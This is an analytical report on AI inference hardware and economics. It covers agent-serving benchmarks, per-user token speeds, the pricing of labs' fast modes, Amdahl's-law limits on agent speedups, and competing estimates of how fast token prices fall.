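Memory capacity matters far more in this test than in the earlier ones. When SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K3 on one server of eight B300s, the memory left over after loading the weights held about 3.25 million tokens of KV cache. Throughput rose until about eight sessions were running. With more sessions, the server kept discarding caches it soon needed again, and the share of input it could reuse fell below 10%, compared with a theoretical 95%. Each time it loses a cache, the server has to reprocess perhaps 140,000 tokens instead of processing about 1,000.

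Agents also get lower top speeds than the older tests suggest. B200, B300 and GB300 machines could all serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user in the test with 8,000-token prompts, but none reached that speed in AgentX.

Artificial Analysis runs a similar benchmark, AgentPerf, which also replays coding sessions. Its main measure is how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while giving each one a minimum speed. This suits an operator with a fixed power supply who wants to know how many agents the site can support at a useful speed.

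### What peak arithmetic speed misses

Peak arithmetic speed, the usual measure of a chip, has grown steadily. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of machine-learning hardware has grown by 43% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated a doubling time of 2.3 years for arithmetic speed and about four years for both memory capacity and memory bandwidth. These trends are per chip, and performance per dollar and per watt also depend on the chip's price and power draw.

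Because memory limits decoding, better memory can raise output even when arithmetic speed stays the same. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Its memory bandwidth is only about 1.4 times that of the H100 (4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*). The extra capacity probably accounts for much of the rest of the gain, because it allows larger batches.

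MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, shows gains closer to the growth in peak arithmetic. Companies submit their own results under shared rules. Soterra Labs' *MLPerf Results* explains that a system can answer in any order with no time limit in the offline scenario, but has to keep up with arriving requests in the server scenario. Nvidia's list of MLPerf results gives 420,659 tokens a second for 72 GB300s running DeepSeek R1 offline and 289,712 for 72 GB200s. The GB300s were therefore 45% faster, with 50% more peak 4-bit arithmetic.

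The cloud company Lambda reports a smaller improvement in a later round. Four GB300s running gpt-oss-120b were 29% faster than four B200s offline and 22% faster in the server scenario. Lambda had no result for four B200s, so it halved the best result for eight. It calls the difference "pure hardware", but the halved figure is an estimate and could be too high or too low.

Faster arithmetic doesn't necessarily make a chip cheaper for running agents. The B300's peak 4-bit arithmetic is 50% faster than the B200's, but SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Inference Costs* put the B300's cost per token 10% higher for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens a second in AgentX. The two chips ran different software.

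In November 2026, Epoch AI proposed a different measure, the Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li introduced. It compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

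Such requests need little prefill but a lot of memory, so a chip with fast arithmetic and little memory is idle most of the time or runs out of memory. The GB300 therefore scores 8 times as high as the H200 on the index, although its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

The index models what hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half of the modelled figure. That error affects a comparison between chips only if it differs from chip to chip. Hopper software is mature, and Patel and colleagues thought the H200 was already close to its theoretical peak in their DeepSeek tests, so the H200 may fall less far short of its modelled throughput than the GB300 does. In that case, the GB300's real gain over the H200 would be less than 8-fold for now and would grow as the GB300's software improved.

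The next table compares the index with tests and makers' claims. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the early figures for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, from engineering samples. SemiAnalysis published them in July 2026 and said it hadn't verified them. The AgentPerf numbers come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, and the AgentX figures are claims by Nvidia.

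| Newer and older system | Workload | Measure | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H200 | Epoch AI's index | Requests per GPU (modelled) | 8 times | Epoch AI |
| GB300 and H200 | AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents per GPU | 41 times | Wccftech |
| GB300 and H200 | AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents per megawatt | 24 times | Wccftech |
| GB300 and H200 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 15 times | Nvidia |
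| GB300 and H200 | AgentX, Kimi K3 | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 80 times | Nvidia |
| Vera Rubin and GB300 | Epoch AI's index | Requests per GPU (modelled) | About 2.2 times | Epoch AI |
| Vera Rubin and GB300 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 30 times | Nvidia |
| Vera Rubin and GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | Throughput per megawatt | 5.4 times | CoreWeave |
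| Vera Rubin and GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | Performance per dollar | 5 times | CoreWeave |

The two AgentPerf rows differ because newer chips use more power. A GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, but the figures per megawatt imply that each GB300 accounted for about 1.7 times as much power. An operator short of GPUs would therefore gain more than one short of electricity. Price also reduces the gain. Nvidia claims up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt on AgentX, but only up to 10 times lower cost per million tokens.

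Kimi K3 probably gains much more than DeepSeek V4 Pro because of its size. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take 1.4 terabytes, but a server of eight H200s has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the model has to be split across servers with slower links between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, or 0.8 terabytes, so it fits in one server with some room for caches. Both fit easily in a GB300 rack, which has 20 terabytes.

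If the earlier comparisons are a guide, the gap between 2.2 and 30 for Vera Rubin comes mostly from the speed required per user. Nvidia chose 160 tokens a second, and the GB300 can't reach 200 on this workload, so at 160 it probably serves very few agents, which makes the ratio large. Epoch AI's index counts requests instead and, as iXBT describes it, sets no minimum speed. For an operator who runs many agents at moderate speed, 2.2 is the more cautious planning figure and CoreWeave's 5 is an optimistic one, though the gain could be much larger than either for an operator who sells fast agents.

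Even the cautious figures imply faster progress than the rise in peak arithmetic from Hopper to Blackwell would suggest. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, partly because Vera Rubin can't repeat all the changes that came with Blackwell, including bigger racks and support for 4-bit weights.

### Serving one user as fast as possible

GPUs are weakest at very high per-user speeds, and tests show that memory bandwidth isn't the reason. Writing one token with the open-weight model GLM-5 for a single user requires reading about 21 gigabytes of weights. A server of eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second, so bandwidth alone would allow about 3,000 tokens a second. The fastest conventional system in SemiAnalysis' data, a GB300 rack with speculative decoding, reached 181 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts.

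Most of the lost time goes to starting and coordinating small programs. A normal serving engine launches thousands of them on the GPU one after another, and each launch takes time whether the program processes one user's token or a thousand. The TileRT software instead compiles the whole decode stage into one program that stays on the GPU. On eight B200s, it reached 340 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 494 with 1,000-token prompts, without changing the hardware. This supports the earlier estimate that fixed delays limit per-user speed more than reading does.

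TileRT is expensive to run because each decode server handles only one request at a time. At 340 tokens a second per user, it processed 160 tokens a second per GPU in total, compared with about 240 for a GB300 rack that gave each of 12 users 154 tokens a second. It also supports few models, because engineers have to rebuild much of the program when a model's design changes. Even so, Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast versions of their models that run on it.

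Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova build the same idea into the chip, and Nvidia now offers Groq processors of its own. These chips can run faster than a GPU with any software, but they are harder to put to other uses. An operator can switch GPUs between fast and cheap service in minutes through software, whereas the mix of special chips is fixed at purchase, so a wrong forecast leaves either idle machines or customers who can't get fast tokens.

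Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, tested several of these designs at Harvard and Meta. They ran Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, and separate tests of basic operations, on chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, Google and Intel's Gaudi line, and compared these chips with Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. The best chip depended on the batch size, the length of the text and the size of the model.

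A chip's speed on individual operations can be a poor guide to how fast it runs a large model. A Groq chip was up to 300 times as fast as an H100 on individual operations, but a large model needs hundreds of Groq chips, which have to exchange results constantly. When Golden and colleagues calculated the decode speed of a 70-billion-weight model with a 128,000-token context, Groq was among the best options only if they ignored the time spent on communication.

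The researchers used a first-generation Gaudi because Amazon's cloud offered no other, and they measured SambaNova's power on an older model than the one they tested for speed. They had no Blackwell GPUs. The study is therefore better evidence about how the designs differ than about which one to buy in late 2026.

### Software and idle machines

Test results go out of date quickly because software keeps improving. AMD nearly doubled the throughput of one DeepSeek R1 setup at the same per-user speed between December 2025 and January 2026, without new hardware. The GB200 rack's maximum throughput rose by 20% in a little over a month, but a well-tuned H200 setup didn't improve at all over four months. Tests run in a new chip's first weeks therefore tend to understate its eventual gain over an older chip. Tests can also overstate the gain for buyers who use ordinary software, because results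 that depend on a vendor's own engine are hard to reproduce without it.

Developers now tune their software against AgentX. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to open-source serving software that used it as a target, and say most also help with real traffic. This tuning may raise AgentX scores faster than it improves performance on work unlike a coding session.

How well software fits the chip affects closed models too. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for one chip may not make full use of another. Google can design Gemini around its own chips, so tests of open models on those chips may overstate Google's cost of serving Gemini, and no outside benchmark can settle whether they do.

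Benchmarks also keep the GPUs busy, while real demand rises and falls over the day. If an operator pays for the GPUs around the clock but has customers for only half the hours, the cost per million tokens rises from the 11 cents in the Kimi K3 tests to 22 cents.

Golden and colleagues found that Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi systems draw 10% to 60% more power when idle than Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so these designs lose more of their advantage in quiet hours. During decoding, Nvidia's GPUs drew only 45% to 60% of their rated maximum, while Cerebras, SambaNova and AMD's chip drew 75% to 100%. A comparison that assumes every chip draws its rated maximum therefore overstates the energy Nvidia's chips use in decoding by about a factor of two. However, an operator who has to reserve the full rated power for every rack pays for that capacity even when the chips draw less.

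## Speeds measured on the services people use

Outsiders can find out which speed a provider has chosen to sell only by paying for the service and timing it, because hardware tests don't show this.

### How Artificial Analysis times a service

Artificial Analysis tests each service every six hours on four workloads: single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, and agent tasks that take several turns. In each run, every provider gets the same prompts under the same kind of load. The company takes the median speed for each workload in each run and averages those medians over five days. The headline speed is the simple average of the four results, so it can differ from the speed on every workload. For example, a service that delivers 100 tokens a second on three workloads and 40 on the longest prompts gets a headline speed of 85.

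Providers have a reason to cheat on speed tests, because requests run faster in smaller batches. The benchmarking company's terms forbid them from singling out its requests for special hardware or smaller batches. It checks by sending identical requests from accounts that it opens as an ordinary developer would. Its averages are therefore better evidence of the speed users get than a provider's "up to" figure, which describes the best case.

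The speed figures don't show whether a provider gained speed by storing the weights at lower precision, which may make the answers worse. All the tests run from one Google region in the central United States, so distant servers have a longer wait before the first token. Since November 2026, Artificial Analysis has counted tokens the way each provider does. Before that, it used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for every provider. A provider whose tokenizer cuts text into 20% more tokens now scores 20% higher for delivering the same words at the same pace.

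Comparing speeds over long periods is even harder because the default test has changed. It used prompts of 1,000 tokens until March 2026, then 10,000 tokens until November. The headline speed then became the average of four workloads and began to include the initial wait. A jump in a model's published speed around either date may come from the change in the test.

### Standard speeds have barely moved

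Laboratories usually advertise a fast service as a multiple of their own Standard speed, so dividing the fast service's speed by that multiple gives a rough Standard speed.

In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a speed of roughly 56 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship. That October, the coding company Windsurf claimed that its SWE-1.5 model ran at 950 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies about 73 for Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison, in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, recorded that claim and many of the launches described below.

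The figures for August 2026 are similar. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, "up to 14×" the Standard speed, which implies a Standard speed of about 54. Cerebras had earlier described the same 750 tokens a second as up to 10 times the regular speed, which implies 75. Joyce Er's Cerebras blog post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) compared the service with speeds from Artificial Analysis and found it 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at about 68 tokens a second.

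OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, seems to be slower. *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Astra's Ultrafast version reaches 300 tokens a second in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That is up to 8 times the Standard speed, which would then be about 38 tokens a second. This fits a measurement from Vercel, a hosting company that passes customers' requests on to model providers and displays the resulting speeds. Its page *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* showed 84 tokens a second for the Fast version. OpenAI advertises Fast mode as up to 2.5 times Standard, so Standard would run at 34 tokens a second or somewhat more.

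These estimates are imprecise, since most of them divide a best-case figure by a best-case multiple, but they don't indicate that flagships got faster between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. Anthropic's newest model may be an exception. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's claim that the November models write up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions. If Fable 5.1 ran at about Fable 5's speed, Fable 5.2 could reach just under 90 tokens a second.

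Hardware improved severalfold over the same period, so the gains went to something other than speed. Some probably went to running larger models, which are slower. OpenAI lists Astra's Standard price at $50 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that Astra is a big model. But providers can also use better chips to make tokens cheaper instead of faster. Erdil estimates that each chip generation adds about 25% more speed, so nearly flat speeds would not be surprising even if models had stopped growing. Nobody outside the laboratories can separate the two effects without knowing the models' sizes.

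Buyers who don't need the newest model have seen a much larger gain. OpenAI claims in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at nearly nine times the speed. This is the vendor's own figure, and OpenAI doesn't define what it means by speed. Much of the gain must also come from better training rather than from the chips, since better training lets a small model match an older large one.

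### The fast modes of 2026

Fast services existed before 2026, but mostly for open-weight or smaller models. Willison noted that Groq served a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 330 tokens a second in July 2024, and that Cerebras served one at 450 that August and at 2,000 by the end of October. A year later the Chinese company Moonshot offered a faster version of its trillion-weight Kimi K2, which ran at 40 tokens a second instead of 10. It cost twice as much as the slower version, and Moonshot planned to raise that to four times as much a month later.

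In 2026 the leading American laboratories began to sell faster access to their best models. Anthropic released a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February. It cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal prices, for about 2.5 times the speed. It was half price for the first nine days.

OpenAI took a different approach five days later with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which ran on Cerebras hardware at about 1,000 tokens a second and soon at 1,200. Spark was a smaller model than GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI called it "a smaller version"), so it gave up some quality for speed. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, GPT-5.3-Codex took much longer and drew a far better pelican, though a single drawing is weak evidence.

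On 5 March OpenAI added a fast mode for GPT-5.4 in Codex, with 1.5 times the speed and, by its account, the same intelligence. According to the Codex documentation page *Speed*, fast mode used credits at twice the normal rate for GPT-5.4 and 2.5 times the normal rate for the later GPT-5.5. Google built speed into a model instead of selling it as an option. In May it marketed Gemini 3.5 Flash as four times as fast as other frontier models, according to the French business site Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse*.

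On 30 July OpenAI added Fast mode to its API, offering up to 2.5 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the price. Two weeks later it released a preview of Ultrafast to selected customers without giving a price, and said it would widen access as its capacity grew.

OpenAI announced prices for Ultrafast with the Astra version at its developer day at the end of September. Ultrafast costs $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens, six times the Standard rate. It is up to six times as fast as Standard in the API and up to eight times as fast in Codex.

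Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, not Cerebras wafers, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* by Nvidia's Dion Harris (2026). Harris quotes OpenAI engineers who say they used OpenAI's own models to write faster low-level code for these chips, much as TileRT's developers did for open models.

Prices fell in November. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast for the new GPT-6.2 models at three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

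| Launch in 2026 | Service | Speed, relative to Standard | Price, relative to Standard | Price multiple divided by speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| March | GPT-5.4 fast mode in Codex | 1.5 | 2 (credits) | 1.3 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol Fast mode in the API | Up to 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast in the API | Up to 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
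| November | Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | Up to 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

All of the speeds in the table are the sellers' claims.

### How much of the premium is cost

SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K3 give a rough idea of how a provider's costs rise with speed. On a GB200 rack, the cost per token rose 36% when the speed per user went from 30 to 50 tokens a second, and fivefold when it went from 30 to 150. Interpolating between the tested points suggests that 75 tokens a second (2.5 times the starting speed) would cost about 2.2 times as much per token as 30.

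Most of the prices above are close to that curve. Fast mode offers 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, and Astra Ultrafast offers six times the speed for six times the price. The match could be partly luck, because the curve is for Kimi K3, which isn't one of these models, and no laboratory has published its own. Still, it suggests that a provider can charge these prices without losing money on the faster service.

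Anthropic's first fast mode cost nearly three times what the Kimi K3 tests would suggest. Anthropic may have had little spare capacity in February, or may have charged what impatient customers would pay. On Erdil's estimate of how customers value speed, the faster tokens were worth even more to them than Anthropic charged. Nine months later the company charged twice the price for the same gain in speed.

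OpenAI plans to double the Ultrafast premium for GPT-6.2 on 1 March 2027. The cost of running the chips won't double then, which also shows that the multiple is partly a commercial choice.

The premium is also an imperfect guide to the cost of speed because it applies to every kind of token, though a fast mode mainly speeds up output. Astra's cached input costs $1 per million tokens in Standard mode and $6 in Ultrafast. Most of a coding agent's tokens are cached input, so the sixfold rate applies mainly to text that the server has already processed. The extra revenue from these tokens may help pay for the faster output.

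Buyers also don't always get the advertised speed. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Fast mode*, the system may move some requests to Standard speed, at the Standard price, when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. As a rule of thumb, traffic above a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. OpenAI doesn't guarantee response times for Astra's Fast mode.

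The service a request goes through can affect speed as much as the mode does. WorkOS, a software company, ran the same agent work through the OpenAI API and through the service behind Codex. Whole runs took 1,544 seconds through the API and 2,230 through Codex, a 1.44-fold difference. At the time, Codex's Fast mode offered 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the credits, so it would have made Codex only slightly faster than the API. The size of the gap is uncertain because WorkOS did only four runs through each service.

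### Amdahl's law

Over those whole runs, WorkOS measured only 39 output tokens a second through the API and 28 through Codex. Much of an agent's elapsed time goes to things other than generating tokens, and a fast mode doesn't speed up most of them.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain for the whole task. If a share p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, then

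overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The gain can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. If a task spends a quarter of its time on something other than generating tokens, faster token generation alone can make it at most four times as fast.

Er reports a 5.6-fold gain on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks such as writing reports and building financial models. Cerebras ran it on 31 July with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, both in Codex at medium reasoning, so the comparison is between two speeds of one model, as applying Amdahl's law requires. Er doesn't say whether the slower runs used Standard or Fast mode.

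The slower runs probably used Standard mode. Fast mode had reached 2.5 times Standard speed the day before, so Ultrafast, at 14 times Standard, would be 5.6 times as fast as Fast mode. That equals the overall gain, so if the slower runs had used Fast mode, none of their time could have gone on tools or anything else that Ultrafast didn't speed up. If they used Standard, the formula with s = 14 and an overall gain of 5.6 gives p = 0.885, which means about 11.5% of the original time went on steps that didn't speed up.

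For a task that took an hour, that means about 53 minutes of generation and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts generation to about 4 minutes, so the task takes just under 11. Faster tokens can't shorten the other 7 minutes, which are now nearly two-thirds of the total, so even instant generation would make the task only 8.7 times faster than before. If Ultrafast really generated tokens 10 times faster, Cerebras's earlier figure, and not 14, the fixed part was smaller, at about 9% of the original time.

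Er's other test is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast finished about seven times as fast, although it writes tokens about 11 times as fast. But the models may have written different numbers of tokens, and they ran in different agent software, so the test can't show how much of the time didn't depend on token speed. Cerebras, which makes the chips that run Ultrafast, ran both tests itself.

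### Waiting for tools, tests and people

GDP-Val is a favourable case, because an agent writing a report rarely waits for slow programs. The table shows how much faster agents would run at the speed multiples in this section, across the range of tool time measured in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, if everything except tools sped up by the full multiple.

| Share of time spent on tools | Tokens 2.5 times as fast | Tokens 6 times as fast | Tokens 14 times as fast | Instant tokens |
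|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 48% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Paying the premium for a faster model helps less with tool-heavy work, because the tools run no faster. If a customer pays six times the price for six times the speed, an agent that spends 48% of its time on tools finishes only 1.8 times as fast. The extra money would often be better spent on faster test machines.

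Nat Ives, who runs Nvidia's business in France, the Benelux countries and the Nordics, told Journal du Net that an agent's speed also depends on where its tools are and how it reaches them. An agent may need ordinary processors, storage, a network connection and another company's system before it can continue, and Journal du Net reports that this link often determines the agent's speed. The same limit applies to one of the uses OpenAI describes for Ultrafast. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and the company expects them to fit several rounds into a working day. That will work where the model's reading and writing took most of the night, but an experiment that needs eight hours of computing will still take at least that long.

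Amdahl's law assumes a fixed workload, but operators can change the workload. They can run tests in parallel, or let the agent draft its next step while a test runs and discard the draft if the test fails. They can also use the time saved for more reasoning or more attempts, so the task takes as long as before but the result may be better.

Human approval is also a fixed step, and often a long one. Suppose a task takes an hour, with 30 minutes of generation, 10 minutes of tests and 20 minutes of waiting for someone to approve a change. Generating tokens 14 times as fast cuts the total to 32 minutes, and the same 20-minute wait rises from a third of the total to 62%. Without the approval step, the task would take 12 minutes at the faster speed.

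Fast answers can also shorten some of the human delay. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher whom Er quotes, used to wait a couple of minutes for a task to finish. Now it finishes before he has turned to something else, so he is still there to read the result. This helps with short tasks that one person follows closely. On longer tasks, where the agent has to wait for a reviewer, each increase in token speed makes the approval step look more expensive to whoever pays for the speed.

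## Price records: cost per token and cost per task

Providers publish their prices, so anyone can track the cost of AI over time without measuring server speed. All the studies that do this find that tokens have become cheaper, but their estimates of the fall range from 7% to 900-fold a year. (A 10-fold fall means a price drops to a tenth of what it was.) The estimates differ mainly because each study holds something different fixed: a model, a test score, a price bracket or an estimate of ability.

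### One model or one level of ability

The simplest method is to track each model's price over time, which rarely changes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one case of a company changing the price of a closed model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared each model's price with its price a month earlier and found that prices fell 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

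This method misses most of the savings because they come from new models. Suppose a provider sells a model for $10 per million tokens, and six months later a rival sells an equally good one for $5. Neither company has changed a price, so the method shows no fall, but a buyer can halve the bill by switching.

The measured fall in price depends on which models are compared. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) uses the same GPT-3 price but ends with GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 in July 2026, a 60-fold fall. Neither comparison holds ability fixed, and the second gives a smaller fall because Luna is a far better model than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

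### Where 9-fold and 900-fold come from

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given test score was falling. It took the scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, recorded the cheapest model that could match each score over time, and fitted a trend to the prices. The prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The study covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

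The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is a typical case. In March 2023 GPT-4 got 33% right and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, got 53% right and cost $0.12. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because its trend line through the six cheapest models of the period starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

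The 900-fold figure seems to come from matching GPT-4o on the same test, where Epoch AI's fitted prices imply a fall of about 870-fold a year. The record covers four models over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. It would have fallen 900-fold in a year only if the same pace had lasted another five months. The slowest falls, of about 9-fold a year, come from matching the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo over about a year and a half. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

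How fast costs appear to fall also depends on how the trend line is fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a LessWrong post, used three ways of fitting the same data on the cost of reaching fixed scores on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot. The longest estimate of the time it takes the cost to halve was 2.4 times the shortest.

### Counting the tokens as well

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses, so two later studies measure the cost of answering the benchmark's questions instead.

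Epoch AI published a new series on 28 September 2026 that shows costs falling 13-fold a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the series tracks the cost of having a model answer one GPQA Diamond question, counting only models that score at least 81.25%. Its data start in 2023 and Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier years, so the claim that AI has become hundreds of thousands of times cheaper in five years depends partly on extrapolation.

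Tom's Hardware also reports an easily misread comparison, in which OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question and GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well a year and a half later for $0.0004. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, far above the series average. The article gives o3's score as 75%, below the threshold, and dates the model's release to January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, competition maths problems (AIME) and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The study's main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

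For these models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. Across all models, the falls were smaller, at 3.8-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 7-fold on AIME and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

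These rates are well below most of Epoch AI's figures from 2025. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they count tokens, they leave out the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

### Averages across the market

Price trends based on a test score follow the cheapest model that can reach that score, and few buyers use that model for everything. Du and Zhu look at wider groups of models and find that prices fall much more slowly.

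Du sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into tiers. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models up to $5 and flagships more than $5. The economy price halved every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and the mid-tier price every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). Du found no clear trend for flagships, because new reasoning models kept entering at high prices. OpenAI's o1-pro, for example, cost $150 per million input tokens.

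The tiers make these rates hard to interpret. If a model improves at the same price, the rates show no fall in price, and if its price drops far enough, it moves to another tier. Du also applies the price limits inconsistently, since the mid-tier trend includes GPT-4 at $30. The fitted lines explain only 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-tier prices.

To compare prices at a fixed level of ability across the whole market, Zhu first estimated one ability score for each model from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that allows for some tests being harder than others. Zhu then regressed list prices on ability to show how the price of a given level of ability changes from month to month. Economists call this a hedonic index and have used it for computers for decades.

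Zhu's main estimate is that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole fall came from better models selling at similar prices. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

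Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July 2026. That could be the start of a slowdown, but it could also be timing, because the index falls sharply only when important models arrive. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in July, and the July figure may not include it because new models sometimes enter Zhu's data a month late.

| Study | What stays fixed | What the price is for | Period | Fall per year |
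|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A score on one of six benchmarks | A million tokens | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | At least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond | One question | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A score on one of three benchmarks | A benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | A price tier | A million input tokens | 2020 to March 2026 | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier) |
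| Zhu | Estimated ability | A million tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | The model itself | A million tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

### Why the rates differ

How fast the price falls depends heavily on the score required. In the GPQA Diamond results of Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. When an ability is new, only one or two large, expensive models have it. Competitors and smaller models then catch up, and the price drops quickly from a high starting point. Cheap models have had the older abilities for years, so the price of those abilities has less room to fall.

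The start date matters for the same reason, since a record that begins when a model first reaches a score includes the steepest part of the fall in price. Tom's Hardware reports that the cost of a given level of performance in Epoch AI's data fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. It suggests that progress may be slowing or that more expensive energy and chips may be holding prices up. The cost of every ability may also fall more slowly over time.

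Zhu's own data support this explanation. The lowest price among models above the median ability of January 2025 fell 1.6-fold a year, and among models in the top quarter it fell 2.3-fold. Both rates are close to Zhu's market-wide rate and well below 13-fold, even though they also track the cheapest model above an ability threshold. When the record began, 14 models had already met the lower threshold and 7 the higher one, so the early, steep part of the fall was over.

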